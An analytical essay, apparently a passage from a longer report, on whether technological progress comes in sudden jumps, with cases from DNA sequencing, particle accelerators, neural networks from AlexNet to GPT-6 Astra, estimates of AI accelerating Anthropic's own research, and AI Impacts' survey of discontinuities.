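| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.15 million | 35% | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.15 million | $7,743 | 82% | 5 months |
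| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 | $525 | 22% | 33 months |

NHGRI's well-known graph compares these costs with Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The history article *More than Moore's Mores* notes that NHGRI itself describes the comparison as informal and arbitrary. The graph also makes a recent slowdown easy to miss, because sequencing costs are still far below the Moore's law line even though they have fallen more slowly than the line since 2011.

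### Reading millions of fragments at once

The steep fall began when the centres replaced Sanger's method with massively parallel sequencing. In the version that came to dominate, a technician fixes millions of fragments to a glass surface, and each one is copied on the spot to form a small cluster. The machine then repeats a short cycle:

1. It washes the surface with bases that carry coloured dyes. Each growing strand takes up one base, which blocks any more from joining.
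2. It photographs the surface. The colour of each cluster shows which base has just joined.
3. It removes the dye and the block.

Each photograph records one base from every cluster. If a surface held 100 million clusters, 100 cycles would read 10 billion bases. One of Celera's machines, at 580 reads a day, would have taken more than 80 years to read that many.

The new reads were only 75 to 150 bases long, so they overlapped less and were harder to place. NHGRI assumes sixfold coverage for Sanger's method but thirtyfold for these machines. That coverage was enough for the cheap genomes of 2008 only because the Human Genome Project had produced a reference sequence by 2003, against which a computer could line up the short reads.

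| Report | Cost per million bases | Coverage | Cost per genome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2007 | $397.09 | 6 | $7.15 million |
| January 2008 | $102.13 | 10 | $3.06 million |
| April 2008 | $15.03 | 30 | $1.35 million |
| October 2008 | $3.81 | 30 | $0.34 million |

The January 2008 figures come from a different new machine with longer reads, which is why they assume tenfold coverage.

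### A jump or a change of rate

Up to October 2007 the natural logarithm of the cost per genome fell by 0.426 a year. The largest step in the changeover came in the next report, three months later:

ln(7.15 ÷ 3.06) ÷ 0.426 − 0.25 ≈ 1.7 years

No ten-year jump appears in the cost of sequencing. Extending the earlier trend as a straight line gives an even smaller jump. If the cost had kept falling by the same number of dollars each year, it would have reached zero by about April 2008, so the drop could not have come more than half a year early.

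Quarterly reports might split one large event into several small ones. Treated as a single event, the fall in the cost per genome from October 2007 to October 2008 is 6.1 years ahead of trend. The cost per million bases gives 9.9 years, almost enough for a moderate jump, but it overstates how much cheaper a genome had become because it doesn't account for the fivefold increase in coverage that short reads required.

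NHGRI may also have recorded the change late. In May 2007, 454 Life Sciences presented James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, with his own genome, read with a new parallel machine. The company's founder put the cost at $1 million, according to doc.surf. That would be about five years early compared with NHGRI's figure of $9 million for April, though the founder's estimate may leave out much of what NHGRI counts.

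Sequencing output comes closest to a jump. NHGRI's centres read 123 billion bases in the year to October 2007 and 2.7 trillion the year after, on almost the same budget. Output had been growing by about 28 percent a year since 2002, so the new total in raw bases was 11 years ahead of trend, or about five years after allowing for the extra coverage.

The series therefore shows faster progress but no sudden jump. On a logarithmic scale, costs fell four times as fast as before for four years. By October 2011 they were 12 years ahead of the old trend, but no single quarter contributed as much as two of those years. By May 2022 the lead had shrunk to less than eight years.

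The speed-up in NHGRI's data also appears in the output of the Joint Genome Institute, a Department of Energy centre. The institute sequenced about 1.5 billion bases a month in 2003. According to Physics Today, it sequenced 43 billion in all of 2008 and 256 billion in 2009, and expected to reach 1.1 trillion in 2010. Its output rose to about two and a half times the 2003 rate by 2008, then grew sixfold in the following year.

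Although parallel sequencing was a new principle, costs took four years to fall so far because the first machines were much less productive than later ones. Their makers lengthened the reads and fitted more clusters into each run, and the centres learned to prepare samples better and use less of the expensive chemicals. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand attribute most of the fall in costs, especially after 2007, to new machines, but also emphasise these smaller savings.

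A later step shows how easily the choice of start date can create a jump. In mid-2015 the centres began using Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, a set of machines sold to work side by side. The chemistry had hardly changed, but the cost per genome fell to $1,363 from a previous low of $3,970 six months earlier. This was 4.4 years ahead of a trend starting in January 2012, a bigger lead than in any quarter of 2008, because progress had been slow. It was 112 years ahead of a trend starting in January 2014, because the record low had barely fallen in the year before. The 112-year figure is unreliable, since it rests on two nearly equal costs in a noisy series.

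### What a genome costs now

NHGRI's series ends in 2022, as does Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing*. More recent figures are mostly prices or company claims, which usually cover less than the full costs NHGRI counted.

*Sequencing Costs*, a guide for researchers planning experiments, uses $3 per billion bases as a price that most advanced machines could achieve in August 2025. Thirtyfold coverage of a human genome takes 90 billion bases, so the sequencing would cost $270. Preparing the DNA costs extra. A cancer clinic may need more than ninetyfold coverage of a tumour, which would more than triple the sequencing cost.

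At the rate of decline since 2011, NHGRI's full cost would have reached about $230 by August 2025. The $270 figure covers only sequencing, so it is not evidence that costs have fallen faster than that trend.

Companies advertise both lower and higher figures. Complete Genomics' *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* (2024) promotes a "sub-$100 genome". Even if $100 had been the full cost in September 2024, it would have come only about four years early. Traders Union's *AI powers deep genomics gains* reports that Pacific Biosciences claims about $345 per genome and credits a new sequencing platform and better analysis software. Its machines produce longer reads, which are more useful for assembling a genome from scratch, so the higher price does not mean its technology is behind.

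### Particle accelerators

Particle accelerators are another large scientific enterprise that has progressed smoothly. They use electric fields to speed up charged particles, usually so that physicists can study their collisions. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2019) looked at the energy of the particles, the energy available in their collisions, and the Lorentz factor, which is a particle's total energy divided by its energy at rest. It treated each as a single exponential trend and found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate.

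The record stayed smooth because physicists kept replacing designs that were reaching their limits. The simplest accelerators push particles through one high voltage, and sparks limit how high that voltage can go. Ernest Lawrence's cyclotron used a magnet to bend the particles' paths so that they crossed a modest voltage many times. But as particles approach the speed of light, they gain less speed from each push and fall out of step with the alternating voltage.

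The synchrocyclotron solved this by slowing the alternation to match. But its magnet had to cover the particles' whole spiral path, so larger versions soon became too heavy and expensive. A synchrotron strengthens its magnetic field as the particles gain energy. This keeps them on one circular track, so the machine needs magnets only along the ring. Later designers squeezed the beam with alternating magnets, so each magnet could be smaller, and then used superconductors to produce stronger fields.

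The table shows the approximate beam energy of some leading machines. The last column shows the result of applying the standard formula to these machines alone, with an exponential trend starting in 1932.

| Date | Machine | Energy in millions of electronvolts | Years ahead of trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1932 | Cyclotron, Berkeley | 1.2 | |
| 1946 | Synchrocyclotron, Berkeley | 190 | |
| 1953 | Synchrotron, Brookhaven | 3,300 | 1 |
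| 1959 | Synchrotron with alternating magnets, CERN | 24,000 | −1 |
| 1972 | Larger synchrotron, Fermilab | 200,000 | −7 |
| 1984 | Synchrotron with superconducting magnets, Fermilab | 800,000 | −7 |
| 2010 | Large Hadron Collider, CERN | 3,500,000 | −20 |

Beam energy rose about three-million-fold, but only one of these machines was early, by about a year. The later ones arrived much later than the early trend implied. This is only a rough check, because the table leaves out many machines.

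AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in collision energy, although a jump seems more likely on this metric. When a fast particle hits a stationary one, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. A proton with a trillion electronvolts that hits a proton at rest makes only about 43 billion available for creating new particles. Two such protons that collide head-on make two trillion available, nearly 50 times as much. The AI Impacts data come from a single chart in a set of lecture slides, so a missing machine could change the finding.

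Designers could also choose almost any energy they could afford. For a proton moving at nearly the speed of light:

energy in billions of electronvolts ≈ 0.3 × magnetic field in teslas × radius in metres

An accelerator ring with half the radius and the same magnets reaches half the energy and is still useful, but half a critical mass of uranium is not enough for even a weak bomb.

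## Neural networks from 2012 to 2026

A neural network is a program that passes its input through layers of simple calculations, controlled by adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on examples. Builders can make a network almost any size they can afford, and a smaller one usually still works, but less well. Networks trained this way have produced most of the results since 2012 that people call sudden leaps in AI. Some of these results beat the previous best by a wide margin, but earlier results often cover too short a period to show how many years of progress that margin represents.

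### AlexNet

In the ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, researchers wrote programs to sort photographs into a thousand categories. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the program's five best guesses. In 2012 AlexNet, a network from the University of Toronto, got 16.4 percent wrong. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, every other entry in the first three contests got at least 25 percent wrong.

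AlexNet was a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns at every position in an image. Yann LeCun had used such networks to read handwritten digits in the 1990s. The Toronto team trained a much larger one, with 60 million parameters, on 1.2 million photographs. Training took about six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

The best error rate was 28.2 percent in 2010, as AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* reports, and about 25.8 percent in 2011. If the error rate falls in a straight line, AlexNet's size in years is:

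(25.8 − 16.4) ÷ (28.2 − 25.8) − 1 ≈ 3 years

AI Impacts thinks error rates are unlikely to fall in a straight line, because going from 50 percent wrong to 49 percent should be easier than going from 2 percent to 1 percent. It gets four years using the logarithm of the error rate and six using one divided by the error rate.

None of these reaches ten years, but the trend is based on a single year's improvement. If the 2011 winner had got 27 percent wrong instead of 25.8, AlexNet would have been more than ten years ahead of the logarithmic trend. The contest had probably not run long enough to show whether AlexNet was a jump.

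There is better evidence that the rate of progress changed. The winning error rate fell by about 9 percent between 2010 and 2011, then by an average of 39 percent a year until 2015, when it reached 3.6 percent. The better of two people who took the test got 5.1 percent wrong. Most of the leading teams switched to convolutional networks soon after AlexNet and kept finding ways to train deeper ones. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) also found that the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months.

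### AlphaGo

In 2013 Grace reviewed progress in Go, chess and three other areas of computing. Hernandez and Brown quote her conclusion that improvements tended to be small and formed a fairly smooth curve over several years. By 2013 the best Go programs played about as well as strong amateurs.

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. The following March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Like earlier programs, AlphaGo looked ahead through possible moves. It also used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who would win from each position. DeepMind trained both networks on millions of positions from games between strong players and on games that AlphaGo played against itself.

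The table uses DeepMind's published ratings. The last column is based on AI researcher Paul Christiano's estimate that Go programs had been gaining 200 points a year.

| Program | Date | Rating | Years ahead of trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crazy Stone, a leading commercial program | By 2015 | 1929 | |
| AlphaGo, against Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3144 | Up to 6 |
| AlphaGo, against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3739 | 2.6 |
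| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4858 | 4.8 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5185 | 0.9 |

No single version was ten years ahead of the one before, but together they gained over 3,200 points, or about 16 years of progress. Christiano thought programs had already reached the starting level by 2012, so he subtracted five years and got 11. After allowing for faster hardware and exaggerated ratings, he settled on about ten years.

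He reached that figure in 2021 during a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky thought computer Go's rise from good amateur play to better than any professional in about four years was an enormous leap. Christiano had first measured progress in stones, the handicap a weaker player receives, and put AlphaGo Zero about six years ahead. Yudkowsky suspected someone had picked this unit with hindsight to make the result look predictable. Christiano replied that a stone was just his name for a fixed difference in rating, and that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014. But when he redid the calculation in rating points, his estimate went up.

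Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the cause of AlphaGo's large gain. Christiano argued that hardly anyone had invested in Go before and that DeepMind put far more engineering into AlphaGo than anyone had put into an earlier program, so a large gain was less surprising than in a field where many companies were already competing. Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo as a case where a better idea beat years of accumulated work.

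Computing power during the game explains little of the gain. On one machine with eight graphics chips, the 2015 AlphaGo had a rating of 2890. Running it on 176 chips across many machines added only 250 points. AlphaGo Zero used a single machine and beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. This supports Yudkowsky's emphasis on method, though DeepMind also spent heavily on finding the method and training the networks. The gains were large even if Christiano's argument explains why nobody made them sooner.

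### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Since 1994 a contest called CASP has tested predictions every two years on proteins whose shapes researchers have found but not yet published. Its main score runs from 0 to 100 and is the average of four percentages, the shares of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.)

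The hardest targets are proteins unlike any whose shape is already known. DeepMind presented these as the best team's median scores on them.

| Contest | Best team's median score |
| --- | --- |
| Six contests, 2006 to 2016 | Roughly 30 to 40, with no clear trend |
| 2018 (AlphaFold) | 58.9 |
| 2020 (AlphaFold 2) | 87.0 |

AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 across all the targets in 2020. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, considers a score of about 90 comparable to a laboratory result.

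Both versions of AlphaFold use evolutionary clues about which amino acids are close together. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, and comparing related proteins across species can reveal these pairs. Other teams were already using neural networks to find such pairs by 2016. The first AlphaFold predicted distances between amino acids, and a separate procedure then searched for a shape that fitted them. AlphaFold 2 produced the shape directly and passed its answer back through the network several times to refine it.

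The size of the jump depends almost entirely on the earlier trend it is measured against. If the best score had been rising by half a point a year and stood at 40 in 2016, the first AlphaFold was 36 years early. If the score hadn't been rising at all, the formula gives no value. AlphaFold 2's gain was bigger but only about one year ahead of the pace between 2016 and 2018. Anyone who treated the 2018 result as the start of a new trend would have expected a result like AlphaFold 2's by 2021.

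By the summer of 2021, a University of Washington group that had heard only an outline of how AlphaFold 2 worked had built RoseTTAFold, which came close to its accuracy. The two AlphaFolds were probably a real jump after progress had stalled, but they put DeepMind less than a year ahead of its nearest competitor.

### GPT-3

A language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Researchers measure its errors by its loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. For example, a model that always gave the right piece a probability of 1/6 would have a loss of 1.79.

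OpenAI released a paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. It had trained a series of models of different sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters, and found that their loss followed a smooth curve:

loss ≈ 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048)

Here *C* is the amount of computation used in training. Ten times as much computation reduces the loss by about 10 percent, and the largest model fell close to the curve. GPT-3 was not far ahead of the trend in size either. The largest earlier language models of this kind had grown from 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019 to 17 billion a year later. If that exponential growth had continued, a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would have arrived about eight months later than GPT-3 did.

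The range of things GPT-3 could do surprised people. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, but it could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples. It added two-digit numbers correctly every time and three-digit numbers 80 percent of the time. The next largest model in the series, with 13 billion parameters, got about half of the two-digit sums right and less than a tenth of the three-digit ones.

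In their 2021 debate, Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether any measurement of progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3 captured the change that people had felt. Christiano said that a big improvement was to be expected because GPT-3 had cost about 100 times as much, and that it was still quite stupid. Yudkowsky agreed that it had few uses, comparing it to a self-driving car that handles 99 percent of situations on the road but is worth almost nothing until it can handle the rest.

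The smooth loss curve is good evidence that GPT-3 was not a jump in predicting text. It doesn't settle Yudkowsky's question, because before GPT-3 nobody could tell from a forecast of the loss that a model at that level would be able to add three-digit numbers.

### Emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei of Google and his colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They listed dozens of tasks on which models scored no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved rapidly.

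Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that the scoring created most of these jumps. Suppose a model must get all ten digits of a sum right to receive any credit. If it has the same chance *p* of getting each digit right, independently of the others, its chance of a correct answer is *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
| --- | --- |
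| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The model improves steadily in the first column, but in the second it seems to learn nothing for a long time and then suddenly succeed. Multiple-choice tests can have a similar effect. A model that gives the right option 24 percent probability and a wrong one 26 percent gets no marks, but a small shift towards the right option gives it full marks.

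Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92 percent of the supposedly emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under multiple-choice scoring or scoring that required an exact match. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for arithmetic, its performance improved smoothly with model size. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly, just by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

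This explains many of the jumps, but it doesn't make them unimportant. A sum with nine correct digits out of ten is usually useless, so an all-or-nothing score may be closer to what users care about. A telegraph cable has a similar threshold, since it is useless until it reaches the other shore. Partial credit would help people anticipate such a threshold if they knew which score to track and how high it had to go.

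Graphs of emergent abilities also usually plot performance against a model's size or training computation, not against dates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. Even an ability that goes from nearly absent to reliable over a tenfold increase would take that long to emerge if developers built models of every size along the way. The change looked more abrupt with GPT-3, which skipped most of the sizes in between.

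### A few large steps or many small ones

Models have also improved because developers found better ways to train them. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a language model needed 22,000 times less computation in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance, an average gain of 2.83-fold a year. This gain could have come from hundreds of small refinements or from a few breakthroughs, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which.

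Researchers started with a small modern language model, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half of the computation. The savings also overlapped, so the modern model was 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, rather than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the individual gains.

The older design, the LSTM, reads a text in order and keeps a running memory of it. Most language models since 2018 have been Transformers, a design from 2017 that can compare each word directly with all the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. The advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy target, 29-fold at a harder one, and about 77-fold at the scale of the largest projects in 2017.

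Extending these curves to the scale of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold, which the paper divides as follows. Each share is a fraction of the logarithm of the total gain, because the individual gains multiply.

| Change | Gain | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
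| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |

They conclude that progress has been more punctuated than a smooth exponential trend suggests, with rare changes of design between long periods of refinement.

At the average rate of 2.83-fold a year, the Transformer's 77-fold efficiency gain equals about four years of progress, so it was not necessarily a ten-year jump. But this calculation is partly circular because the average includes the Transformer's own contribution. If efficiency had doubled only every five years before 2017, the same gain would equal 31 years of progress. Gundlach and colleagues didn't measure a separate rate for the period before 2017, so the size of the jump in years remains unknown.

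Developers got the Transformer's full benefit only gradually, as they trained with more computation. It was a modest improvement at small scales and a huge one at large scales. The measured rate of progress therefore also depends on the baseline model. Recent models seem to gain 63 percent a year in efficiency over an LSTM trained with the same computation, but their advantage over a standard Transformer stays at about twofold.

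The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3, so most of the 3,360-fold gain is extrapolated. The two largest changes still account for most of the gain when the researchers raise or lower the measured difference between the curves by 25 percent. The total gain is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate. The discrepancy could come from improvements the researchers left out or from an error in Ho's estimate, which another researcher thinks is about ten times too high.

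Better training data is the most important omission. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, thinks most of the progress that people credit to algorithms may come from data. Estimates of the overall speed of progress also tend to agree without confirming each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three that put the time for costs to halve at six to eight months, and argues that they measure different things and that two of them are misleading. The evidence suggests that model design advanced through a few large steps rather than many small ones, but it does not yet show this for progress in training as a whole.

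### Faster progress since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, an increase of roughly 90 percent in the rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Progress on that measure sped up by a smaller amount, 40 percent, in October 2024.

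The change came at about the same time as reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first in September 2024. Epoch AI reports that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, while models without this training have gained 6 a year.

To check whether the speed-up was real, Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed clear acceleration since 2023. For those three, two straight lines, one before the change and one after, gave the best predictions.

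No model in this record comes close to being a jump. At the old rate of 8 points a year, a ten-year jump would require a single model to beat the previous best by more than 80 points, but the best score rose by only about 17 points between September 2024 and November 2025. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scored 142.7, about 6 points more than a smaller model from three months earlier, which put it half a year ahead of the old rate.

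These figures depend on how the index turns test results into points. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. Part of the speed-up could therefore come from the scale, or from developers working hardest on the skills that tests measure. The similar change in METR's figures makes this less likely, though both measures favour tasks whose answers are easy to check.

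### ARC-AGI-3

Scores on individual tests can change far more abruptly than an index. ARC-AGI-3 gives a program a series of unfamiliar games without explaining the rules, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 percent. The best score was 30.2 percent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September.

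Scores on the test rose from almost nothing in six months. There are no scores from before March, so there is no earlier trend to show whether the July score was a jump. The September score was about three months ahead of a straight line through the first two. Passing a threshold may explain part of the rise, because a program that can't work out what a game is about will fail however well it would have played.

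On the same day, the foundation reported a score of 99.9 percent for the same model. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it can see and remember. The 62.7 percent score came from a standard harness that treats all developers' models alike. The 99.9 percent score came from a harness that used features OpenAI designed to manage what its model keeps in view during a long task.

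The foundation uses the standard harness to compare models, so 62.7 percent is the right figure for measuring progress since March. The 99.9 percent score is better evidence of what GPT-6 Astra can do with well-chosen software around it. Plotting 0.5 percent in March and 99.9 percent in September on one graph would count a change in software as progress in the model. The scores on the two harnesses differ by 37 points, which is more than the best standard score rose between July and September.

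### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI companies now use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. If this speeds up research, the next models will arrive sooner and could speed it up further. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the company was less certain in a private version of the report. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under twofold. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a speedup of more than twofold plausible.

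In September Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration. That month it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR reached a higher figure in November, after its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing researchers. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

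The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). METR had results for models that Anthropic had finished in recent months but not released. Mowshowitz says that without those results, one could argue that scores jumped once, with the Claude Mythos model, and that the rate otherwise didn't change.

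METR is confident that Anthropic didn't get this speed-up by increasing its training computation faster than before. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports several of METR's reservations, including that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. If so, the doubling may be partly specific to Anthropic or to how it tests its models.

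Anthropic's employees gave much larger figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using Anthropic's best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because they came from informal polls that took little effort to answer.

Even an accurate figure of 12 would not mean that the company was progressing 12 times as fast. Suppose half of a researcher's time goes on coding and AI makes that half 12 times as fast. If the other half takes as long as before, the researcher gets through projects only 1.85 times as fast:

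1 ÷ (½ + ½ ÷ 12) ≈ 1.85

Extra experiments may also be less valuable than the ones a researcher would have chosen first. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, uses similar reasoning to argue that individuals can be more than twice as productive while overall progress speeds up by less than a factor of two.

In an earlier experiment, METR (2026) compared AI agents with people at making a small language model train faster. People had been spending very roughly $2,500 of labour on each 1 percent improvement. The agents were better value only for budgets below a limit that METR estimated at between zero and $3,000. The result is preliminary and covers one task, but it fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI mostly assists researchers and does not yet replace them.

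Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion about Anthropic, because the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much, and promised a separate analysis.

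Anthropic's speed-up is a change of rate rather than a jump. A year at 1.9 times the old rate puts the company about 11 months ahead of its earlier trend. At a steady two times the old rate, it would take ten years to get ten years ahead. The steep fall in DNA sequencing costs after 2007 was a much larger acceleration.

Progress could speed up again, however, if AI took over more of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives one reason why this might not produce a sudden leap. If the best new methods work only at large scale, as the Transformer's history suggests, automated researchers could find much better algorithms and still have to wait for enough computing power to benefit from them. METR saw no sign that computing power, data or a lack of new ideas would stop progress at Anthropic within the next 12 months, but it is not confident of this because its view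 of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

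## How common sudden jumps are

A few famous examples can't show how common sudden jumps are, since people remember cases like the atomic bomb partly because they were sudden. AI Impacts counted the jumps in 38 trends, from bridge spans to deaths from syphilis, across about 21 areas of technology.

| | Ten years or more | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
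| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of the 38 trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |
| Trends with two or more | 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

The 88 jumps came from 63 events, because one event can cause jumps in several trends. Ten events produced all 14 large robust jumps.

| Event | Metric | Size in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
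| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second working cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, a German weapon, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
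| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| High-temperature superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

A jump of this kind is very unlikely in any given year. The average trend had about 0.001 large robust jumps a year, and the trends with at least one averaged only 0.002. At 0.001 a year, a trend has about a 1 percent chance of such a jump in a decade and nearly 10 percent in a century. The 0.001 figure gives every trend equal weight, however long its history. Pooling the years of all the trends gives a rate of around 0.0002, but many of those years are ancient and have poor data.

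Large robust jumps made up 1.4 percent of new records in an average trend, but 14 percent of its total progress. In trends with at least one such jump, they made up 38 percent of progress. A forecaster who ignored them would be right in most years but could badly underestimate how far a trend would go.

### Why these figures are an upper bound

The share of trends with a large robust jump is probably lower than 32 percent for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to have one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 trends contain such a jump, and researchers hear of 40 percent of those but only 4 percent of the rest. They will collect 20 trends with a jump and 38 without, so 34 percent of their collection will have one, compared with 5 percent of all trends.

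On the other hand, the researchers may have missed some jumps, because they followed some trends for only a short period. Grace ended the project thinking that jumps were more common than she had assumed. She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as evidence that few existed, but the team later found many where it wasn't particularly looking for them. She concluded that its deliberate searches had not been very effective.

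### Where the jumps cluster

Jumps were most common in what AI Impacts calls product features. These are useful qualities that are not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. Measures closer to that purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person can clean in a day, had fewer jumps.

| Kind of metric | Trends | Trends with a jump | Number of jumps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product feature | 16 | 13 (81%) | 73 |
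| Basic physical quantity, such as particle energy | 8 | 4 (50%) | 8 |
| Close to a product's purpose | 6 | 2 (33%) | 2 |
| All others | 8 | 1 (13%) | 5 |

With so few trends, the difference between 81 and 33 percent could be due to chance. If the kind of metric made no difference, a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in 19. If one more of the six purpose-related trends had contained a jump, the probability would have been about one in six.

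The trends also overlap, so the evidence is weaker than these odds suggest. Four of the trends measure the height of the tallest structure in slightly different ways. Each has five to eight jumps, so together they account for at least 20 of the 88. Three more trends measure speed across the Atlantic, and they include four of the ten events behind the large robust jumps. Single product features probably jump more often than broader measures, but the data can't show how much more often.

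Some jumps may appear because it is hard to choose a curve for the trend. Ten trends looked linear at some times and exponential at others, and Grace reports that all ten had jumps. Trends with a consistent shape were about half as likely to have a jump.

Jumps also tend to occur when a trend speeds up. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change of rate, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace suggests that a jump may signal further fast progress, but she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The connection is partly a result of the method, because the first advances of a faster trend can count as jumps from the old one.

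### A sample of fifty technologies

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid selecting for jumps by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. The list's editors probably weren't thinking about jumps. He judged each technology himself after reading about it, mostly on Wikipedia, so he could include technologies with no usable figures. He thought 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24 percent of the sample. Even if all his judgements were right, the sample is small enough that the true share of technologies with big jumps could be anywhere from about 14 to 37 percent.

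To compare this with the 32 percent from AI Impacts, Sempere assumed that the jumps in a third of the 12 technologies would prove large and robust on closer study. That gives four technologies, or 8 percent of the sample. One of the AI Impacts researchers offered a rough check on this assumption, based on seven technologies that Sempere thought had big jumps and that the team had already investigated. The team had found jumps in three of them, all large and robust. Three-sevenths of 12 is about five technologies, or 10 percent of the sample.

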